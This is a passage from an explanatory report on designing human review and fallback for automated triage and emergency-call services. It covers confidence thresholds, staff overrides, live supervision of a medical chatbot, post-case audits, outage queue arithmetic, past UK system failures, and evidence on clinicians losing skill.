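With a threshold of 0.80, a nurse checks 100 callers' answers before they take effect, including 30 of the 64 wrong ones. If she corrects 80% of the errors she sees, she fixes 24, and 40 remain. With a threshold of 0.95, she checks 300 answers, including 50 wrong ones. At the same rate, she fixes 40, and 24 remain. Raising the threshold therefore requires 200 more checks and corrects 16 more errors, or one for every 12.5 extra checks.

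The nurse reviewed ten of the 24 remaining mistakes but didn't catch them, which more time or better training might change. She never saw the other 14 because the model was confident in its wrong answers, so no improvement in her work can help those callers. To reach them by raising the threshold, the service would have to send her some or all of the other 700.

The model's confident mistakes can also fall mostly on one group. If the training records contain few breathless callers who turned out to be seriously ill, the model may confidently rate all breathless callers as non-urgent, so none of them would reach the nurse.

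Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows how many errors a review rule can miss. The rule flagged every answer with a score below 0.99. In the main set-up it flagged 36.0% of the 1,200 answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. But about 126 wrong answers, about a third of all the errors, would still have gone through without review.

In another set-up, where the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a topic, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, or about 11, although the model was wrong about 378 times. Roughly 370 of those errors would not have reached a reviewer. Yorke cautions that the procedure may have read the score before the model chose its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. A manager told only that the service "sends uncertain cases to staff" could not know about either problem.

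The study involved no actual reviewers, but a service that changes its model or its instructions could still cut the number of cases that reach staff from hundreds to almost none, even if the threshold stays the same. Yorke notes that British government guidance recommends testing the triggers for handing over to a person. A service should repeat that test after every change, using cases with known outcomes.

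Services can partly make up for the blind spot by treating the two answers differently. Since a wrong "non-urgent" does more harm, the phone line could accept "urgent" at any confidence but require 0.99 for "non-urgent". It could also send all breathless callers to a nurse, however confident the model is, and check a random sample of other confident answers.

### Overrides before the result takes effect

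In the designs so far, the software or the caller triggers the handover, but with an override, staff do. In Idaho Falls, emergency communications officers review every call the software has handled before sending anyone out, and staff in Akron review the details it has gathered before officers respond. They can correct a wrong address or a misunderstood complaint in time. But if they read only the software's notes, they won't notice what it left out.

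Even Australia's home-care system lets assessors override its result, with recorded reasons, in a narrow set of cases, such as to recommend end-of-life care. The assessor has met the person, so those reasons can include facts the form had no place for. The planned review for exceptional circumstances would come after the older person has received a decision.

Recorded reasons for overrides are most useful when the service compares them with all the cases they could apply to. If assessors override 2% of results overall but 30% for people with a rapidly progressing disease, the formula probably gives that disease too little weight, or the assessors share a mistaken belief about it.

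The record doesn't include wrong results that staff accepted. A service could occasionally ask staff to explain why they agreed with the software, which might also make them read the case more carefully. If managers use the record mainly to find people who override too often, staff will learn to stop overriding, and the software will appear to have improved.

Spain's VioGén system for domestic violence cases lets officers raise the risk rating it assigns. The officer decides with the woman in the room and her answers on the screen. If the officer raises the rating by mistake, the woman gets more protection than she needs.

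A raise-only override still slows the service for other people if staff numbers stay the same. If nurses on the phone line raised 5% of the 88,300 non-urgent callers, they would add 4,415 calls to the 11,700 in the urgent queue, an increase of 38%, and some callers with real emergencies would wait longer. The service can limit the delay by adding nurse hours or by having a senior nurse review raised ratings when the queue grows too long. It also has to check that staff use the override at all, since Spanish officers rarely did.

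### A physician watching every chat

Closer supervision is possible while a system is new. In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, a physician watched each patient's chat live through a shared screen. The patient could not see the physician, who had instructions to step in if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, the chat caused serious distress, there was a potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

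No chat met these criteria for stopping, but the physicians spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. A count of stopped chats would have missed all three, so a service that supervises a chatbot should also record smaller interventions like these.

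After every chat in the study, the supervising physician also talked to the patient to clear up errors. The transcript and a summary then went to the clinician who saw the patient within five days, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned (27%), they said they'd had no chance to read either document. The patients still got their appointments, whatever AMIE had told them. This was probably the most important safeguard, and a triage system that decides who gets an appointment lacks it.

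Besides emergencies, the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Two patients with excluded problems still reached the chat because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A rule that limits software to certain cases can fail when it relies on what someone wrote down beforehand.

Live supervision saves no staff time, since every chat occupies a physician, so it makes sense as a step towards a system that needs less of their time. The team began with ten patients and paused to read all the transcripts. But evidence from such a stage may not apply to the next version. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses were slow, so the hundred chats without a stop were split between two models.

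### Checking cases after they close

New Orleans also began with complete checks and later relaxed them. OPCD told Fox News that it had reviewed every call the software handled in its first three months and found none that the software had wrongly taken or wrongly passed on. A compliance team still audits the calls. Such checks happen on a schedule or at random, so they don't depend on a complaint or on the software flagging uncertainty. The auditors don't take over calls, but they can have the rules changed for later callers.

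The clean result is reassuring about common faults, but less so about rare ones. Carbyne counted about 3,500 calls in a 90-day period. If the software handled that many during the three-month review, finding no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly one in 1,000, or about three calls every three months. Rare events like the attack on Bourbon Street, which came roughly a year after the review ended, are unlikely to turn up in any three-month period, however carefully someone listens to the calls.

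Auditors also need more than the recording, because when a caller says yes and hangs up, it sounds the same whether they meant the known crash or a second one around the corner. Auditors have to check whether anyone reported another incident nearby soon afterwards, or ring the caller. How many cases they need to check depends on how rare the errors are, as the earlier audit calculations showed.

### Which errors each design can catch

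The designs miss different errors, so a service can choose combinations in which one covers for another.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, default to a person (New Orleans) | Calls that fall outside the permitted task | A caller who says yes but means another event |
| Staffed line alongside (Lake County) | Any failure of the automated line, if the caller recognises an emergency | Emergencies that callers take for something minor |
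| Transfer on request (Salem) | Mistakes the caller notices | Mistakes the caller doesn't notice, or can't speak about |
| Transfer on signs of distress (Volusia County) | Danger that shows in certain words or sounds | Danger described in ordinary words |
| Confidence threshold (Yorke's experiment) | Mistakes in doubtful answers | Confident mistakes |
| Override with recorded reasons (Australia, narrowly) | Mistakes staff see and may correct | Mistakes staff accept or may not change |
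| Override that can only raise priority (Spain) | Under-triage that staff notice | Over-triage |
| Live supervision (AMIE) | Harmful advice or distress during the chat | Symptoms the patient never mentions |
| Checks on closed cases (New Orleans) | Repeated faults, in time for later callers | Harm already done, and most rare faults |

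## Can staff take over when the system fails?

A human fallback needs staff, and automation saves money mainly by reducing their number. Sceptics conclude that a service can't keep a fallback ready once software does most of the work, because the staff who could take over have left or forgotten how. Supporters reply that outages are rare and short, so paying a full workforce to stand by for a few hours a year would be wasteful. Both sides tend to underestimate how long even a short outage can delay the people in the queue.

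### A six-hour outage

Suppose a service gets 1,000 contacts an hour. Its software settles 700 and passes 300 to staff, who can handle 360. When the software stops, all 1,000 need a person, so the queue grows by 640 an hour and reaches 3,840 after six hours. Once the software is back, staff get 300 new contacts an hour and can clear 60 more from the queue. Clearing it takes 64 hours, so a six-hour outage that starts at 9am on Monday delays people until early Thursday.

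The recovery time is

outage length × (arrivals − staff capacity) ÷ (staff capacity − normal staff workload)

or 6 × 640 ÷ 60 = 64 hours. The spare capacity at the end of the formula matters most. If staff could handle 500 contacts an hour, they would clear the queue in 15 hours. If the software settled 90% of contacts and the service cut its staff to match, keeping the same 20% margin, they could handle only 120 an hour. Recovery would then take 264 hours, or 11 days.

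These figures assume that contacts arrive at the same rate day and night, that nobody gives up or rings twice, that nobody works overtime, and that staff are as fast on paper as on screen. If working on paper slowed staff by a quarter during the outage, 4,380 people would be waiting, and recovery would take 73 hours. Callers who give up shorten the queue without getting help.

The restored software could also work through the queue. If it settled 70% of the waiting contacts, staff would need about 19 hours to handle the remaining 1,152. But the software can only do this if it has the callers' details. If each contact normally takes ten minutes, so that 60 staff are on duty, typing up paper notes for everyone in the queue at two minutes each would take all their spare time for about 13 hours.

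During the outage, staff could instead try to find the most urgent callers. Suppose 10% of callers are urgent, and staff ask everyone two minutes of questions before deciding whom to help first. In this example, the questions take up more than half of their time, and they miss 10% of the urgent callers.

| What staff do in the outage | Waiting after six hours | Urgent callers among them | Time to clear the queue |
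|---|---|---|---|
| Take contacts in order of arrival | 3,840 | 384 | 64 hours |
| Ask everyone short questions, then help the most urgent | 5,040 | 60 | 84 hours |

Asking the questions makes the queue longer, but far fewer people in it are in danger, so this is clearly the better choice for a health line. It requires staff to sort callers by hand, which is the job the software took over.

### London's ambulances in 1992

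Three well-documented British failures show what backups do in practice. All three involved conventional software, not AI, but a queue grows the same way when either kind stops.

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service had a program that tracked ambulances and proposed which one to send. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), staff at first used it alongside paper copies of each call, corrected vehicle positions by hand and overrode bad proposals. On 26 October, managers removed the paper, rearranged the control room and began sending only the ambulances that the program proposed.

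The program needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing. Staff could no longer easily correct mistakes, so the program lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to the same incident, or sent one that was not the closest. Warnings scrolled off the screens before staff could deal with them. People still waiting rang again, and at the worst point callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer. Yet the service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed technically and had done what its designers intended.

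The next afternoon, staff went back to printing each call and contacting the nearest ambulance station. With extra call-takers, this worked reasonably well. Staff had last worked that way two days earlier, so they still remembered how.

Shortly after 2am on 4 November, the computer locked up. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. The standby server did not take over. Its designers had planned it for a control room without paper, and nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were now using. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not lost any, then worked with paper, radio and telephones. The disruption was small because it was a quiet time of night, so the episode shows little about how well staff could have managed on paper at midday. The inquiry noted that no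 coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

### NHS 111 on paper

NHS 111, the phone line for urgent medical advice, had to work on paper for much longer. On 4 August 2022, its software supplier, Advanced, discovered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money. Advanced took its systems offline, including Adastra, which 111 staff used to send ambulances, book out-of-hours appointments and issue emergency prescriptions. Up to 85% of 111 providers used Adastra, according to Computing's *Cyberattack hits NHS 111, users warned of delays*.

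Nobody could properly measure how well staff managed on paper after the cyber-attack on NHS 111 software, because the attack damaged the service's records as well as the service. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, August 2022* (2022) shows that staff answered 51.8% of calls within a minute, up from 43.3% in July. But recorded calls fell from 60,000 a day to 49,400, and NHS England warned that many areas had missing or under-reported data. In the first days, the BBC's *NHS 111 software outage confirmed as cyber-attack* quoted both a Welsh statement that the outage was "far-reaching" and an NHS England spokesperson who said disruption was minimal.

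Answering the phone also depended less on Adastra than any other part of the job did. According to Patient Safety Learning, most staff still didn't have the system almost three weeks after the attack, and GPs could not see patients' records during urgent consultations. Pulse's *NHS 111 cyber attack still affecting GPs three weeks after start* reports that GPs in urgent care had to share records as Word documents. One GP commented under the article that handwriting was still better than Adastra and that work had been "nicer and steadier", though this may have been because fewer patients were reaching him.

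The Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced about £3.1 million for poor security (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). The attackers probably used a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two years earlier. The attack and the shutdown affected 658 customers, who lost access to products for 18 to 284 days. At Oxford Health, an NHS trust, the chief executive reported that staff had kept services going "in a sub-optimal manner", and that many had worked considerably more than their contracted hours. Staff may be able to cover a short outage by working overtime, but they are unlikely to keep that up for 284 days.

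### The failed switch at 999

BT, the telecoms company that answers the UK's 999 calls and passes them to the emergency services, had a complete backup platform. At 6.24am on 25 June 2023, its main platform began cutting off some calls. The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) describes how BT decided an hour later to move every call to the backup. The attempted switch failed and turned a partial outage into a total one, and for 79 minutes nobody in the country could reach 999.

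*BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), from the communications regulator Ofcom, found that BT's switch to its backup system failed because of human error. BT had documented the instructions poorly and left the team unfamiliar with the process. Before the backup started, emergency control rooms were ringing back people whose calls had dropped, and many others kept dialling. Once running, the backup struggled with the number of calls. It also had fewer functions, so control rooms had to ask callers where they were, which made every call longer. The service did not return to normal until 4.56pm.

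Ofcom counted nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers, while the government's review had provisionally counted 9,641 callers who could not get through. The emergency services have not confirmed any cases of serious harm. The review also found that officials' advice to ring 101 for the police or 111 for medical help did not apply in Northern Ireland, and that the fire and coastguard services had no alternative number.

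Each of these organisations still had its staff when a tool failed. London's controllers dispatched ambulances every day, 111 staff spoke to callers, and BT had operators to answer the phones. A triage service that had let most of its nurses go could have the same paper forms but few people to fill them in. These cases may therefore make a fallback look easier than it would be after years of automation.

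### One supplier, many services

A service that rents its software also depends on companies it may never deal with. Computer Weekly reported that a fault in Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia on 20 October 2025 disrupted organisations around the world, including HMRC, the UK tax authority. Scott (2025) writes in *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* that from about 9.30am, people who tried to log in to file a tax return or check their details got an error message. Scott points out that the government plans to end offline filing for firms.

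The government said in a statement quoted by PublicTechnology that HMRC's internal connections do not depend on the public internet, and that it has other ways to communicate and "manual fallback processes where appropriate". No AI model failed that day, and most people can file a tax return a day later. But a triage line that sends every caller's answers to a model in one cloud region would stop just as suddenly if that region failed, and some callers could not wait until the next day.

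Shared suppliers also make neighbouring services, the most obvious source of help, less able to step in. When 85% of providers use one system and it fails, a neighbouring provider is probably working on paper too. A contract with a second supplier prevents this national common-cause failure only if the two suppliers do not rent the same data centre or model.

### Whether people keep the skill

Taking over also requires people who can still do the job. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators of industrial plants may lose this ability. Its main argument, quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), is that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but leave them with whatever tasks the designers cannot automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails. The operator must then diagnose the fault and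 control the process by hand, and both skills need practice that operators no longer get once the process is automated. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

On the public health phone line, nurses speak only to callers whom the software has flagged, and about 16% of those callers have emergencies. In an outage, nurses would speak to everyone, and only 2% of callers would have emergencies. A nurse used to the sicker group might treat too many callers as emergencies, which would slow down an already overloaded queue.

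Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021, with the AI on for some days and off for others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

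Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who relied on the AI became less motivated and focused without it. The drop in detection remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. A change in the patients could explain that figure more easily than lost skill alone. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

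A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, though some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period.

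Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Even a temporary effect matters in an outage, because staff are then closer to the position of the Polish doctors. They were relying on the software until it failed and have no time to get used to working without it.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from questioning a frightened caller. But the doctors in both studies still performed the examination themselves, with or without AI. If software did all the sorting of callers, nurses would get no practice at it and could plausibly lose more skill than the doctors did.

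### What readiness requires

Staff need to test the switch to a backup system under realistic conditions. London's standby server and BT's disaster recovery platform both failed when staff first needed them. BT has since simplified its procedure. A service can also reduce the risk by moving a small share of calls first, so that a failed switch does not cut off callers the faulty system was still serving. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to start the switch and a rule for when to do so, such as a certain number of dropped calls in ten minutes.

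Staff need a different trigger for taking over when the software keeps running but gives wrong answers, as London's did on 26 October. A sudden fall in the share of callers rated urgent could be one.

Drills have to include every organisation in the chain. The government's review of the 999 failure found that BT and the emergency services regularly tested their own plans, but often separately. BT did not email the emergency services until 97 minutes after the first dropped calls. The review recommended a joint exercise. Three years after the failure, Ofcom's *Further letter to communication providers* (2026) found that some phone networks still did not regularly make test calls that reach BT's call centre.

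In the service with 1,000 contacts an hour, a one-hour daytime drill with real callers would leave 640 people waiting, and the backlog would take almost 11 hours to clear. Managers could hold the drill at night, but then, much like London's outage at 2am, it would test the forms but not how staff cope under pressure. They could also run the daytime drill in one small area, or use actors and old cases.

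Drills a few times a year may not keep people in practice, so a service can also have staff sort a fixed share of live contacts from scratch. At 5%, staff would take 50 contacts an hour, or about seven each in an eight-hour shift. The software would have settled 35 of those without them, so the practice adds 35 contacts an hour to their work, more than half of their spare capacity of 60. The service could suspend the practice after an outage until the queue is gone. If staff don't see the software's rating first, their answers also provide an independent check on the software.

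It is hard to say whether 5% is enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. If it fell because they lost skill, a few cases per shift might not protect nurses' skills either. A service could check by timing and scoring its staff in each drill, and raise the share if they get worse.

To work on paper during an outage, staff need blank forms, the questions in a fixed order, phone numbers for the places they refer people to, and a recent printout of the queue, because they also lose access to the names of people already waiting. London's staff could check for lost calls because the voice recordings had survived the crash. A service should therefore keep at least one record of callers on equipment that doesn't depend on the triage software.

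### Who should pay for it

The main objection to a human fallback is its cost. If the example service kept enough staff to handle all 1,000 contacts, an outage would cause no queue, but the software would save nothing. A second supplier, printed forms and regular drills would add to the cost. Managers could reasonably argue that spending the money on shorter daily waits would help more people than preparing for an outage that may never happen.

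That argument is strong for services where waiting does little harm. If a parking permit office is down for six hours, it can extend everyone's old permit by a week. How much a service spends on readiness should depend on how much a delay can harm people, and UK telecoms law already uses a similar standard. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) explains that the law required BT to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prepare. Ofcom judged BT's preparations in light of how serious it is when people cannot reach emergency help.

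Even where waiting is dangerous, a service can operate with fewer staff than it used to have. Raising staff capacity from 360 to 500 contacts an hour would give up 22% of the staff savings and cut the recovery time from 64 hours to 15. The service could instead set a minimum based on urgent callers alone. Asking all 1,000 people the two-minute questions takes about 33 staff, and helping 100 urgent callers takes another 17, so the service needs at least 50 people on duty.

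When the software settles 70% of contacts, the service has 60 staff on duty anyway, so protecting urgent callers in an outage costs little extra. When it settles 90%, daily work needs only about 20 staff, who would not have time in an outage even to ask everyone the questions. The service would have to pay for 30 more people than its normal workload requires. On normal days, they could sort a larger share of live contacts and ring back people whom the software rated non-urgent. But their wages would use up much of what the service hoped to save by going from 70% to 90%, so managers should budget for them before approving the change.
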